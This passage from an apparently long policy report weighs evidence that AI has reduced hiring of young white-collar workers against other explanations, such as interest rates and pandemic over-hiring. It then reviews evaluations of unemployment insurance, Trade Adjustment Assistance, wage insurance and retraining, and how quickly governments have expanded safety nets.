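One possible reason is that AI can replace textbook knowledge more easily than knowledge gained on the job. A newly qualified accountant knows the rules, while her manager also knows which clients tend to get them wrong. If this explanation is right, older workers may be safe only for now. Firms that stop training juniors will eventually run short of experienced people, unless AI can do experienced people's work by then.

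Pay hardly changed. Starting salaries for recruits aged 22 to 25 were not clearly related to exposure to AI. The records leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in highly paid office jobs, so they may miss some losses. Still, the pattern is the reverse of what happened to the handloom weavers, whose pay collapsed while most of them still had work.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and other explanations

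Critics objected immediately when an earlier version of the ADP study appeared in August 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Much of the criticism concerned other events since 2022.

The US Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates in March 2022, eight months before the release of ChatGPT. Expensive borrowing makes firms cautious about hiring. But the businesses most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. In one comparison by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed, or 17.8 points after adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. Their measure of sensitivity dates from before 2020 and mostly captures effects on goods-producing industries, so it could miss some effects on office work. However, the gap kept widening after rates stabilised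 and began to fall.

Over-hiring during the pandemic is a harder explanation to dismiss. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed during the pandemic, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall returned it to its 2018 and 2019 level around November 2022. If the fall were only a correction for over-hiring, it should have stopped there, but relative employment fell another 17 points. Excluding computer occupations or technology firms, which expanded especially fast in the pandemic, makes little difference to the result.

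In the same figures, the relative decline did not visibly speed up after ChatGPT arrived in November 2022, which makes it harder to blame AI. The decline averaged about 5 points a year both from mid-2020 until then and afterwards. AI may have taken over as the cause just as the correction ended, but that would be a convenient coincidence. Frank and co-authors also found that exposed jobs were deteriorating before ChatGPT.

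Adjusting for education changes the estimate most. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, and when the researchers account for this, the decline shrinks from 18 points to 9. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduces it to 8, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, employers may be avoiding them for that reason, and the smaller figure is closer to the effect of AI. But if AI threatens graduates' jobs because it can do what they learned at university, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect from the estimate.

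Some evidence suggests that education is not the whole explanation. Among occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have a degree, employment of young people still fell in those most exposed to AI and rose in those least exposed. In these occupations, the gap extends to workers up to age 30.

Remote work may also have hurt beginners, who are harder to train at a distance. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements, and found that remote work accounts for much of the connection between AI exposure and weak hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method as closely as they could with payroll records, and found that exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. The findings seem to differ because the data differ, and neither source covers all workers.

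ADP's customers are also larger than typical American firms. If small companies hired the young people whom big ones turned away, that shift would appear in the study as a loss of jobs. The American Community Survey, a large official survey of households, somewhat supports this objection. Between 2022 and 2024, it shows a gap of only 2.2 points between the most and least exposed young workers, too small to distinguish from zero, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP records.

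Most of the discrepancy comes from education, health care and public administration. In professional, information and financial services, the two sources show similar gaps of 21 and 23 points. The decline in young people's white-collar employment therefore looks real, but the 19 percent figure is not a reliable estimate for the whole country. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings early, descriptive indicators and do not say that AI caused the decline.

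### Comparing people who use AI with people who don't

Exposure describes what AI could do in an occupation. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard studied who was using it in Denmark. They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and 2024, and linked the answers to official records of jobs and earnings. Most employers encouraged staff to use chatbots, and many had set up their own.

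The researchers compared changes in earnings and hours between people who used chatbots and people who did not, and made the same comparison between workplaces. They found no effect on earnings or hours, and could rule out average changes of more than 2 percent two years after adoption. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports the same result, even though workers say chatbots make them more productive and new AI-related tasks are common.

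These results are difficult to reconcile with a large effect on young Americans, because the Danish study found no effect in early-career jobs either. The methods could account for some of the difference. A comparison between firms cannot detect a change that affects all of them, as when employers without chatbots also stop recruiting because they expect to need fewer people soon. Firms that adopt AI may also already be growing faster, which would hide job losses. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention both problems and the difficulty of measuring who has really adopted AI.

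French evidence is more favourable still. Levy Yeyati reports that Philippe Aghion and co-authors found in 2025 that French firms that adopted AI increased employment on average, though the effects depended on how they used it. French and Dutch firms that bought industrial robots also grew, partly by taking customers from competitors, which then cut jobs. Growth at firms that use AI is therefore not evidence that AI creates jobs overall until someone also measures what happened to their competitors.

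### Displacement, missing hiring or the business cycle

The competing explanations imply different patterns in the data. If AI is displacing people who already have jobs, workers should be leaving exposed occupations at a higher rate than other occupations. If employers have only stopped hiring, departures should be normal and young people should account for most of the lost employment. If high interest rates are the cause, job losses should be largest at businesses that borrow heavily and should ease when rates fall. If employers are correcting for over-hiring, the losses should end once employment returns to its earlier trend.

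| Finding | Best fit | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI | Displacement, for an unknown share | Weak sales, over-hiring, or cuts to pay for AI |
| 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs | Missing hiring | Interest rates, over-hiring, or a trend line that is too steep |
| 5.3% fall in call-centre jobs | Displacement or missing hiring | Other self-service technology, or weaker demand |
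| 19% shortfall among young workers at ADP's customers | Missing hiring | Pandemic schooling, remote work, or an older decline |
| No change in Danish earnings or hours | Neither | Effects that reach users and non-users alike |

More of the evidence is consistent with reduced hiring than with displacement. One exception is a study of California unemployment insurance claims, in which Hyman and co-authors found tentative signs of more layoffs among graduates in exposed jobs. In August 2026, Goldman analysts described AI's effects on employment as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers", but Wilkins reports that by late October a Goldman memo described visible effects in finance, telecommunications and administrative services.

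It is uncertain how much of the missing hiring is due to AI. Over-hiring explains the first part of the decline better than AI does, and interest rates probably contributed. Neither explains well why young people's prospects kept getting worse into 2026, mainly in occupations where AI does tasks instead of helping people do them. AI is a plausible cause of this later decline, along with the spread of remote work and the pandemic's lasting effects on education.

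### What AI can do and what firms use it for

AI systems' abilities have grown much faster than any of these effects on employment. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) complete real freelance projects at least as well as the professionals whom clients had paid to do them. At the time, the best agent did so on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

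Between July 2025 and June 2026, the shortfall among young workers grew only from 15 to 19 percent. The payroll records end before the latest models appeared, so they cannot reflect those models' effects. But firms also use an AI system only if they find it worthwhile, and improvements in ability can leave that decision unchanged for a long time and then suddenly change it.

Suppose a firm pays freelancers $500 for a project. An AI agent costs $20 to run, and an expert charges $100 to check its work. If the work isn't good enough, the firm hires a freelancer. With a success rate of 2.5 percent, trying the agent first costs about $608 per project on average, more than hiring a freelancer directly. With a success rate of 41.3 percent, it costs about $414. The firm breaks even at 24 percent. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which scored about 21 percent in the same results, would still cost the firm more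 than hiring a freelancer directly.

Freelance projects also suit AI better than most jobs do, because they come with written instructions and a clear end. An employee often has to find out what the client wants, remember what went wrong last year and take responsibility for the result. Even where AI could do an employee's work, the firm may first have to reorganise everything connected to that work, as AT&T did before it could do without telephone operators.

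Measures of AI adoption differ widely because some count workers and others count businesses. About half of American workers use generative AI, according to surveys that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite. Alexander Bick and co-authors, cited by Levy Yeyati, found that it has spread through workplaces faster than personal computers did. But only 25 percent of US business establishments used AI by late 2026, according to Census Bureau figures that Lichtenberg reports. More than 60 percent of computing and publishing establishments did, while growth in adoption had slowed among establishments with fewer than ten employees. A worker who asks a chatbot to improve an email and a firm that has automated its whole claims department both count as users, so neither measure shows how much work AI has taken over.

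Outside manufacturing, Goldman Sachs finds that industries with higher AI adoption have had weaker employment growth and higher unemployment. This is a correlation across industries, and the industries that adopted AI first also hired heavily during the pandemic.

Layoffs from automation could rise quickly in a recession. Companies have historically delayed such layoffs until downturns, according to Goldman research that Lichtenberg describes in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026). An employer who already knows that software could do a team's work may keep the team while business is good and dismiss it when sales fall. A low number of layoffs during an expansion is therefore weak evidence that the number will stay low.

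If AI displaces one worker in eleven, as that article forecasts, the effects will depend heavily on how quickly it happens. Spread evenly over ten years, the displacement would be about 0.9 percent of the workforce a year, far below the peak on Levy Yeyati's slower path. If employers made all the cuts during a two-year recession, it would be about 4.5 percent a year, well above that peak, and the displaced workers would be looking for jobs when few employers were hiring.

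## Trials and evaluations of help for displaced workers

If employers laid off large numbers of people during a recession, most governments would start with the programmes they already run. Researchers have studied whom these programmes reach, how much lost income they replace and whether they help people return to good work sooner. The effect on work is the hardest to measure, because someone who finds a job after a training course might have found one without it. The most reliable studies compare people who received help with similar people who did not, either by chance or because of an arbitrary rule.

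### Unemployment insurance in the United States

Each American state runs its own unemployment insurance within federal rules and funds it mainly through a payroll tax on employers. To qualify, workers must generally have lost their jobs through no fault of their own, have earned enough over about 12 months, and be looking for work. According to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, most states pay benefits for up to 26 weeks. Florida, Kentucky and North Carolina stop after 12, while Massachusetts pays for up to 30.

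Benefit amounts vary even more. Florida and Arizona replace less than 15 percent of average weekly wages. A clerk who earned $1,000 a week would receive $1,800 in total from a state that replaced 15 percent of her pay for 12 weeks, and $13,000 from one that replaced half for 26 weeks.

In recent years, only about three in ten unemployed Americans have drawn regular state benefits. Some of the others had quit their jobs or had never had one. But in 2022 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that almost 75 percent of potentially eligible people had not applied. According to Munis in *AI job disruption is here*, many did not think they would qualify, and complicated applications put off others.

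The rules also exclude many people whom AI may affect. Graduates who never get a first job cannot claim because they have no earnings record, which is a serious gap if AI's main effect so far has been to reduce hiring. Freelance illustrators and other self-employed people usually cannot claim either, because no employer has paid the tax for them.

People who do qualify for unemployment insurance lose their benefits when they take a new full-time job, even if it pays much less. Suppose a woman earned $50,000 a year, spends 20 weeks out of work on benefits worth half her old pay, and then takes a job at $40,000. Over five years she loses about $65,000 in earnings. Unemployment insurance replaces about $9,600 of that, or 15 percent.

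Fixed time limits on unemployment benefits matter more when people take longer to find work. Benefits that last 26 weeks cover all of a five-month search but only half of a year-long one. Kaymak (2026) found in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* that since late 2022, US unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI, especially among the young. Workers in these occupations are taking longer to find new jobs, but they are not losing jobs at a faster pace.

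When Congress extended unemployment benefits after the 2008 financial crisis, there was little sign that this discouraged people from looking for work, as critics of longer benefits worry it does. Levy Yeyati cites figures from the economist Robert Valletta for eligible people who had been unemployed for at least 26 weeks. Each month, 7.8 percent of them found a job and 9.3 percent left the labour force. Ten more weeks of benefits reduced the share leaving the labour force by about half a percentage point and had little effect on the share finding jobs.

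More time to search can also lead to a better job. After North Carolina cut the amount and duration of its benefits in 2013, people's new jobs paid less and suited them less well. When benefits run out before someone finds work, household spending tends to fall sharply. Unemployment insurance is therefore useful to people with a steady work record who can find a similar job within a few months, but it was not meant to help people change occupation.

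### Two verdicts on Trade Adjustment Assistance

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) offered far more help to far fewer people. Workers displaced by imports could train for a new occupation at public expense and draw extended unemployment benefits while training. The programme spent $441 million on 21,286 participants in 2021, or about $20,700 each (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, 2024).

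The most widely cited evaluation of Trade Adjustment Assistance, published in 2012, concluded that the programme did more harm than good. Peter Schochet and colleagues, working for the US Department of Labor, compared participants with people who had similar backgrounds but drew only ordinary unemployment insurance. According to *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026), participants had almost caught up in employment and earnings after four years but had not made up for the income they missed while training. Including the cost to the government, the net loss to society was $53,802 per participant. The Heritage Foundation's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* cited this evaluation and three earlier ones in urging Congress to let the programme expire.

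In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, Hyman (2018) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Workers who retrained through the programme gave up about $10,000 of income during training but earned $50,000 more over ten years. They were also more likely to change industries and move to places with better opportunities.

A matched comparison like Schochet's works only if the researchers have data on every important difference between the two groups. For example, two machinists with the same age, schooling and past pay might lose their jobs in the same month. One has a brother-in-law who is hiring, so he draws unemployment insurance for six weeks and goes back to work. The other has no prospects and signs up for two years of training. They look identical in the records, so the comparison would wrongly attribute the effect of their different job prospects to the training.

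Hyman avoided this problem by using differences between the investigators who decided whether a group of workers qualified. The Department of Labor assigned cases to them more or less at random, and some approved far more petitions than others did within the same industry. Workers whose case went to a lenient investigator should otherwise resemble those whose case went to a strict one.

The calculation works roughly as follows. Suppose lenient investigators raise the share of workers who enter the programme by 10 percentage points, and all the workers whose cases they handle earn an average of $5,000 more over ten years. If the extra entrants account for the whole difference, they gained an average of $50,000 each.

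Hyman also followed workers for ten years instead of four, which gave training more time to pay off, but the longer period cannot explain the whole disagreement. If a worker is $10,000 behind after two years of training and then earns an extra $7,500 a year for eight years, she is $5,000 ahead at the end of the fourth year. Hyman found that the gains were largest early on, which would put the worker further ahead by then, whereas Schochet's participants were still behind after four years.

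Some of the gap may be due to the Great Recession, when participants in Schochet's study were looking for work. The two studies also measure effects on different people. Hyman's method measures the effect on workers in borderline cases, which a lenient investigator would approve and a strict one would refuse. If a factory had plainly moved to Mexico, almost any investigator would approve the petition, so his method cannot show how much that factory's workers gained.

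Hyman's result is the more convincing of the two because chance helped decide who received support. However, it combines the effects of training and extended benefits, and the yearly gains faded within the decade except in states where training lasted longer. Those states may have offered better courses, or their workers may have had more time to complete a qualification.

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) missed most of the people it was meant to help. Competition from China eliminated up to 2 million jobs, but between 2004 and 2006 the programme covered only about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training.

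One obstacle was having to show why a job had disappeared, since investigators often had to separate the effects of imports from those of new machinery at the same firm. A programme for people displaced by AI would face the same difficulty, and companies that blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway would make it worse. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* lists eligibility criteria among the problems of a separate unemployment scheme for AI. Leibenluft argues that most support for displaced workers should not depend on why they lost their jobs, partly because it would be perverse to treat a well-paid analyst displaced by AI more generously than a cleaner whose employer went bankrupt.

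### Wage insurance for workers over 50

TAA participants aged 50 and over could choose wage insurance without having to retrain. It paid up to half the difference between their old and new pay for up to two years, with a total limit of $10,000. The new job could pay no more than $50,000 a year. Someone who went from $50,000 to $40,000 would receive $5,000 a year. If the woman in the earlier example were over 50 and qualified for wage insurance, public support would replace 30 percent of her five-year loss instead of 15 percent.

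The age limit made the scheme unusually easy to evaluate, because workers who lose their jobs just before turning 50 should have much the same prospects as those who lose them just after. Hyman and colleagues compared workers on either side of the limit, using Census Bureau records on 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms.

Disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which leads some people to stop working. To separate this from the effect of wage insurance, the researchers made the same comparison among workers whose petitions the government had denied. These workers could not get wage insurance at any age, so any change at 50 must have come from something else.

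After this adjustment, access to wage insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points during the first two years. The effect on employment disappeared after four years, but by then eligible workers had earned over $18,000 more, or about 26 percent, not counting the insurance payments. Most of the gain came from going back to work sooner, with eligible workers spending nearly four months less out of work over the four years.

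A large part of the estimate comes from the adjustment for disability benefits. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), the NBER's summary of the study, includes a graph showing that approved workers just over 50 earned only about $10,000 more than those just under 50. The $18,000 estimate depends on the assumption that the disability rules affected approved and refused workers in the same way.

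Hyman and colleagues found no fall in pay at the new job and no sign that eligible workers had gone to worse employers, although people might be expected to accept worse jobs if they know the government will make up half the difference in pay. Their explanation is that job offers get worse the longer someone is out of work. Eligible workers were willing to accept less, but they searched harder and found work sooner, so they received better offers. Contrary to its supporters' hopes, the insurance did not make people more likely to change industries or move, though few people change industries at 50 anyway.

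The scheme appears to have more than paid for itself. The researchers estimate that payments averaged about $2,970 per eligible worker, including those who never claimed, and that administration cost about $149. The government gained an estimated $10,818 per worker from higher taxes and lower unemployment benefits, for a net saving of about $7,700. An ordinary wage insurance scheme would save less on benefits, because TAA participants could draw unemployment benefits for much longer than most people. But the extra tax revenue alone exceeded the cost of the scheme.

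Similar programs in Canada and Germany had weaker results, possibly because of their rules. A Canadian trial in five cities offered to cover 75 percent of lost pay for two years, but only to people who found a full-time job within 26 weeks. In the American study, over 30 percent of the eligible workers who found a job took longer than that. Germany's scheme for older workers required them to apply before they started the new job, and few did.

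In *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories*, Hyman, Kovak and colleagues (2021) studied Trade Adjustment Assistance in Virginia and found that wage insurance and retraining may have similar long-run effects on employment and earnings. Wage insurance is much cheaper, at about $5,600 per recipient. However, the evidence comes only from people aged around 50.

### Retraining

According to the Department of Labor's *Program Year (PY) 2024 Participants Served Among Core WIOA Programs*, only 37,119 of the 187,108 people in the main federal program for displaced workers received training that year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts an average of 1.1 million displaced workers a year who had held their jobs for at least three years, so the number trained was equal to about 3 percent of that average.

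About six months after leaving the scheme, 69.0 percent of people were in work, with median earnings of $9,897 a quarter. The federal job-search service, which is open to everyone and provides no training, had an employment rate of 66.8 percent. The small gap does not measure the effect of training, because the two services have different users and most displaced workers in the scheme received no training either.

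A large randomised trial of the scheme's predecessor provides better evidence. The trial began in 2011 in 28 local areas, and everyone in it could use basic services such as job listings. Some people could also get personal help from staff, and others could get that help plus money for training. Personal help raised earnings, but the offer of training money added nothing measurable in the first 30 months. Many people without the offer found other ways to pay for courses, so the trial shows that extra public money for ordinary courses did little, but not whether the courses themselves were useful.

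Programmes that train people for a particular industry have done much better. In *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022), Lawrence Katz and co-authors reviewed randomised trials of several, including Per Scholas, which prepares people for jobs in information technology. These programmes work closely with employers, choose applicants who seem likely to finish, and help with problems such as childcare that might make them drop out. Participants' earnings rose by more than a tenth, mostly because the programmes got them into better-paid occupations, and the gains lasted for years.

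These trials mostly involved young people and low-paid workers, who had little to lose by starting again. A claims clerk of 45 may lose the higher pay that twenty years of experience earned her at her old employer, so a course that doubles a shop assistant's pay could still leave her worse off than before. The results also don't show how well the training would have worked for applicants whom the programmes turned away. Some of the jobs that participants trained for, such as technical support, are now exposed to AI.

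*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (2025), by Benjamin Hyman and three co-authors, uses records of more than 1.6 million periods of participation in federal job programmes between 2012 and 2023 to compare people who received training with similar people who received only help with their job search. Workers from occupations highly exposed to AI gained substantially from training, although about 25 percent less than workers from less exposed ones.

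Exposed workers who trained for jobs that use AI heavily gained 29 percent less than those who chose more general training, which is a reason not to send every displaced office worker on an AI course. The study uses the same kind of matching as Schochet's evaluation of TAA, so the people who trained may have been more determined to begin with. The gains also came mainly from the most recent years, when employers were short of workers, and might not appear in a recession.

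International evidence suggests that evaluations often end too early. David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber combined estimates from more than 200 studies of programmes for unemployed people. On average, the programmes had almost no effect in the first year after they ended, but the effects grew over the next two years, particularly for training. As Hyman and colleagues note, the same review found smaller benefits for older workers, who also have fewer years left to recover the cost.

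### When help for some job seekers harms others

Even a well-run trial can make a programme look better than it is. Suppose 100 people, split into two equal groups, are competing for 40 jobs that employers will fill whatever happens. Without help, 20 people in each group would find work. If an agency coaches one group, 25 of its members might find jobs, leaving 15 for the other group. Employment is then 50 percent in the coached group and 30 percent in the other, so the coaching seems to have worked very well, but the total number of people in work is still 40.

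*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2013), by Bruno Crépon and co-authors, describes a French trial designed to detect whether job-search help for some people makes it harder for others to find work. The trial offered help to young, educated job seekers in 235 local labour markets. The researchers randomly decided whether to offer it to none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the eligible job seekers in each area, then randomly chose the individuals. This let them compare people who missed out in areas where many others received help with people in areas where nobody did.

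After eight months, people who were offered help were more likely to have a stable job. But the advantage did not last, and it came partly from taking jobs that would otherwise have gone to eligible job seekers who were not offered help. This harm was greatest where jobs were scarce and where participants competed mainly with other educated workers. Overall, the researchers found very little net benefit.

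More advisers would ease the congestion in the queue model, but they would not have solved the problem in France, where job seekers were competing for the vacancies themselves.

In a Danish trial that began in 2005, newly unemployed people in two regions had to attend a job-search course and frequent meetings with caseworkers. Brian Krogh Graversen and Jan van Ours found that half of the participants had left unemployment after 11.5 weeks, compared with 14 weeks for people outside the programme. Pieter Gautier and co-authors later compared the two regions with the rest of the country and found that people in those regions who were outside the programme had begun to take longer to find jobs. Using a model of the labour market, they concluded that a national programme would do more harm than good.

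Retraining need not have this drawback. If hospitals cannot find enough technicians, a displaced clerk who qualifies as one fills a job that would have stayed empty, and leaves one fewer person competing for clerical work. This benefit depends on an actual shortage, and it shrinks as more people train for the same occupation.

### Denmark and Sweden

Denmark lets employers dismiss workers fairly easily but supports those workers well afterwards. Workers can join an unemployment insurance fund, which replaces up to 90 percent of their pay for up to two years. Payments are capped, so people on average earnings get only about half their pay. Recipients must look for work and take part in training or other programmes. The self-employed can join, and new graduates who sign up promptly can qualify for lower benefits without having held a job, so the system covers some people whom American unemployment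 insurance leaves out.

In Sweden, much of the help comes from job security councils, which employers and unions run together. Employers fund them with a small percentage of payroll. A council can begin advising workers as soon as they receive notice, and can arrange courses or help them start a business. Early help is possible partly because Swedish employers have to give notice, while many displaced American workers get no written notice.

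The OECD's 2015 review of Sweden found that more than four in five displaced workers there find a new job within a year, a very good result by international standards. But many of the professionals helped by Sweden's job security councils would probably have found work quickly anyway. The councils grew out of collective agreements and traditionally did little for people on short temporary contracts or at firms without an agreement. Employers pay for the councils' support, and school leavers who have never been hired have no employer to do so.

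*The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries* (Bertheau et al., 2023) is the best comparison between countries, applying the same method to payroll records from seven European countries. Workers in Denmark and Sweden lost the least after displacement, while those in Italy, Spain and Portugal lost about three times as much, mainly because fewer of them found another job. Countries that spent more on training and job-search programmes tended to have smaller losses. But with only seven countries, it is hard to separate the effect of this spending from that of a stronger economy or easier hiring.

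Denmark also has some of the strongest evidence that adults can change occupation in mid-career. Anders Humlum, Jakob Munch and Pernille Plato studied people who could no longer do their old jobs after physical accidents at work. Only some had vocational qualifications that gave them access to a degree course. Those who took a degree that built on their experience, such as construction management for a builder, went on to earn about 25 percent more than before the accident. Humlum, Munch and Plato estimate that the subsidies for these courses paid for themselves four times over. Because a degree takes years, a programme like this needs generous income support as well as teaching.

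### Programmes at several times their present size

Of the American programmes, wage insurance has the best evidence for displaced workers aged around 50. Industry-based training has the best evidence for people who are early in their careers or on low pay, and the Danish results suggest that longer courses can work for experienced workers too. But no trial has shown that any of these programmes would work as well if it served several times as many people.

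Wage insurance under TAA reached just over 30,000 people between 2009 and 2021. Fewer than 0.3 percent of people who filed new unemployment claims were eligible, and employers did not know which applicants were. In a national scheme, employers could lower their offers. A firm that would have paid $40,000 to someone who used to earn $50,000 might offer $38,000, because she would still receive $44,000 with the insurance. The firm would save $2,000 a year, while the cost to taxpayers would rise from $5,000 to $6,000. More people would also search harder for the same vacancies, as in France.

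The federal scheme would need about ten times its current number of places to train a third of the long-tenured workers displaced in an average recent year. Industry-based programmes would have to admit people they now reject and find employers with ten times as many openings. TAA approved nearly 700,000 workers in 1980, but it mainly paid cash then, and its training programme was never that large.

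Governments have expanded no other kind of help as much as cash benefits. In the spring of 2020, US unemployment claims rose from about 2 million to around 30 million, and a temporary programme covered many self-employed people. There were long delays and a great deal of fraud, but most of the money arrived. The expansion supported households during a shutdown in which many people expected to return to their old jobs. It is much weaker evidence about permanent job losses, because people would then need a new occupation as well as an income.

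## How quickly governments change safety nets

In the spring of 2020, Congress created and funded new unemployment benefits within weeks. During the Great Depression, most Americans waited the better part of a decade for any unemployment insurance. Whether safety nets can keep up with automation depends partly on whether the government would respond as quickly as it did in 2020 or as slowly as it did in the Depression.

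### Four American laws

| Cause of the job losses | When it began | Law | First payments | End of the support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Depression | Late 1929 | Social Security Act, August 1935 | Wisconsin in August 1936, other states from January 1938 to July 1939 | Still in force |
| Import competition | After the law | Trade Expansion Act, October 1962 | After the first approval in November 1969 | New approvals stopped in July 2022 |
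| Financial crisis | December 2007 | Emergency extension of benefits, June 2008 | July 2008 | December 2013 |
| Pandemic | March 2020 | CARES Act, March 2020 | April 2020 | July 2020 for a $600 supplement, September 2021 for the rest |

The response to the Depression was slow because the United States had no system to expand. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance* (2024), regular unemployment benefits date from the Social Security Act of 1935. Each state then had to pass its own law and collect payroll taxes for two years before it could pay anyone. Wisconsin paid first because it had passed a law in 1932. Before benefits began, the federal government funded emergency relief from 1933 and public jobs soon afterwards.

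Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) shows that passing a law early is not enough to get help to displaced workers. Congress created the programme in 1962, before the tariff cuts that it expected to put some people out of work. But workers had to prove that a tariff cut was the main cause of the extra imports, and that those imports were the main cause of their layoffs. For seven years, no group of workers met the test. Congress relaxed it in a law passed at the end of 1974. In July 2022, Congress let the government's authority to approve new groups expire, though workers already approved kept their benefits.

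The 2008 extension came much faster. Congress gave people who had used up their regular benefits another 13 weeks when unemployment was still below 6 percent, and added more as the recession deepened. Congress had to keep renewing these temporary additions. In the summer of 2010, with unemployment above 9 percent, they lapsed for seven weeks while senators argued about the cost. *Unemployment Insurance* (Whittaker and Isaacs, 2016) lists the whole programme as expired.

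Congress moved fastest when it extended or increased payments that states were already making. Help took years to arrive when Congress had to set up a new institution or decide who had been harmed by a particular cause.

### The pandemic programmes

The CARES Act is the best evidence that governments can adjust safety nets quickly. President Trump signed it on 27 March 2020, two weeks after declaring a national emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance* describes how the Act extended benefits to self-employed people, contractors and gig workers, whom the state programmes left out. The Act also made benefits last longer and added $600 to each weekly payment.

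Congress gave up some accuracy for speed by choosing a flat $600 a week for everyone, because many state computer systems were too old to calculate a percentage of each person's former pay. A shop assistant who had earned $500 a week might receive $250 from her state and $600 from the federal government, for a total of $850. The economists Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra estimated that at least two thirds of eligible workers could receive more than they had earned.

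Even this simple scheme overwhelmed the offices that had to run it. Applications swamped websites and procedures that agencies had not designed with claimants in mind, according to The Century Foundation, and members of Congress received a great many requests for help. Some people waited months for their first payment. Four years later, in the Senate Finance Committee's *Wyden, Crapo Lead Introduction of Bipartisan Bill to Improve Unemployment Insurance* (2024), senators of both parties agreed that the systems had too often been "unable to keep up".

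The support also ended on fixed dates, whatever the state of the economy. The Congressional Research Service (2020) reports that in most states the last $600 payments covered the week ending 25 July 2020. Unemployment that month was about 10 percent. Most of the other programmes were due to end in December. In mid-December, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2020) warned that roughly 12 million people faced the new year with no financial support. The president signed an extension on 27 December, the day after the programmes lapsed.

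The pandemic put people out of work in every state at once, for a reason nobody disputed. Automation is more likely to affect some occupations before others, and people will disagree about what caused the layoffs. In these respects it is closer to import competition. While Chinese imports were eliminating up to 2 million manufacturing jobs, Congress's main addition to the safety net was a 2002 law that included wage insurance for some older workers. But if employers put off automating until a recession, as Goldman Sachs expects, the layoffs would come at once and be hard to ignore. Congress might then respond about as quickly as it did in 2008.

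### Britain and New Zealand

Britain also acted within weeks in 2020. On 20 March, the government announced that it would pay 80 percent of the wages of employees whom firms kept on without work, and employers could claim the money from 20 April. The government had never run such a scheme before, but employers already reported each wage payment to the tax office, so officials could check claims against existing records.

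The British government has responded more slowly to youth unemployment. About a million people aged 16 to 24 in Britain are not in education, employment or training. In November 2026, the government backed the main principles of a review by Alan Milburn, a former health secretary, which proposes support for each of these young people. According to EconoTimes' *UK Backs Core Milburn Reforms, Sets Out Welfare Plans in Stages* (2026), from April a change to an existing job guarantee will shorten the wait for some claimants, and a policy paper next year will set out full plans.

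Milburn proposes £500 million to start the reforms in 2027/28 (EconoTimes, *Britain Backs Youth Opportunity and Support Guarantees, Leaves Benefits Open*, 2026). That is about £500 for each of the million young people. The review covers youth unemployment in general, not AI, but a drop in hiring affects young people most. A school leaver who cannot find a first job in late 2026 may wait more than a year for the new support.

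Governments can also reduce support quickly. New Zealand changed its law under urgency, a procedure that lets Parliament pass a bill in days, and thousands of young people will lose unemployment benefit as a result (Otago Daily Times' *Thousands of young people to lose unemployment benefit after law changed*). In the United States, the Trump administration has proposed a rule that would require claimants to make more job searches each week (CBS News' *Trump administration proposes stricter work search rules to qualify for unemployment benefits*).

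### Automatic triggers

A trigger is a legal rule that expands support when a statistic crosses a set level and withdraws the extra support when the statistic falls back. Legislators agree on the rule once, before an emergency, so the extra benefits do not depend on a vote during it.

Since 1970, the United States has had a programme that extends unemployment benefits automatically when a state's unemployment meets set conditions. The programme, Extended Benefits, can add 13 or 20 weeks to regular benefits, but the usual test is hard to pass. At least 5 percent of the state's labour force must be drawing unemployment benefits, and this share must be at least 20 percent higher than in the same weeks of each of the two previous years. A state where the share stays at 6 percent for three years fails the second condition, because unemployment is still high but no longer rising.

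Whether a state meets the first condition depends on the share of its unemployed people who receive benefits. NELP's *The Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act Will Help Workers* reports that in Florida, Kentucky, North Carolina and Virginia, fewer than 13 percent did in 2023. At that rate, about 38 percent of the labour force would have to be unemployed before 5 percent were drawing benefits. The share usually rises in a recession, when more of the unemployed have been laid off, and states may choose to use the ordinary unemployment rate as well. Still, the states with the least generous benefits are the least likely to meet this condition.

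Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon and other Democrats have tried for years to replace these rules. The *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025* (Office of Senator Bennet, 2025) sets out a replacement in which the number of extra weeks of benefits rises with the state or national unemployment rate, averaged over three months. The table's last column applies the rates to a national labour force of 170 million, so 4 percent unemployment means 6.8 million people.

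| Unemployment rate | Extra weeks | Total with 26 regular weeks | Additional unemployed people needed, starting from 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 13 | 39 | 2.55 million |
| 6.5% | 26 | 52 | 4.25 million |
| 7.5% | 39 | 65 | 5.95 million |
| 8.5% | 52 | 78 | 7.65 million |

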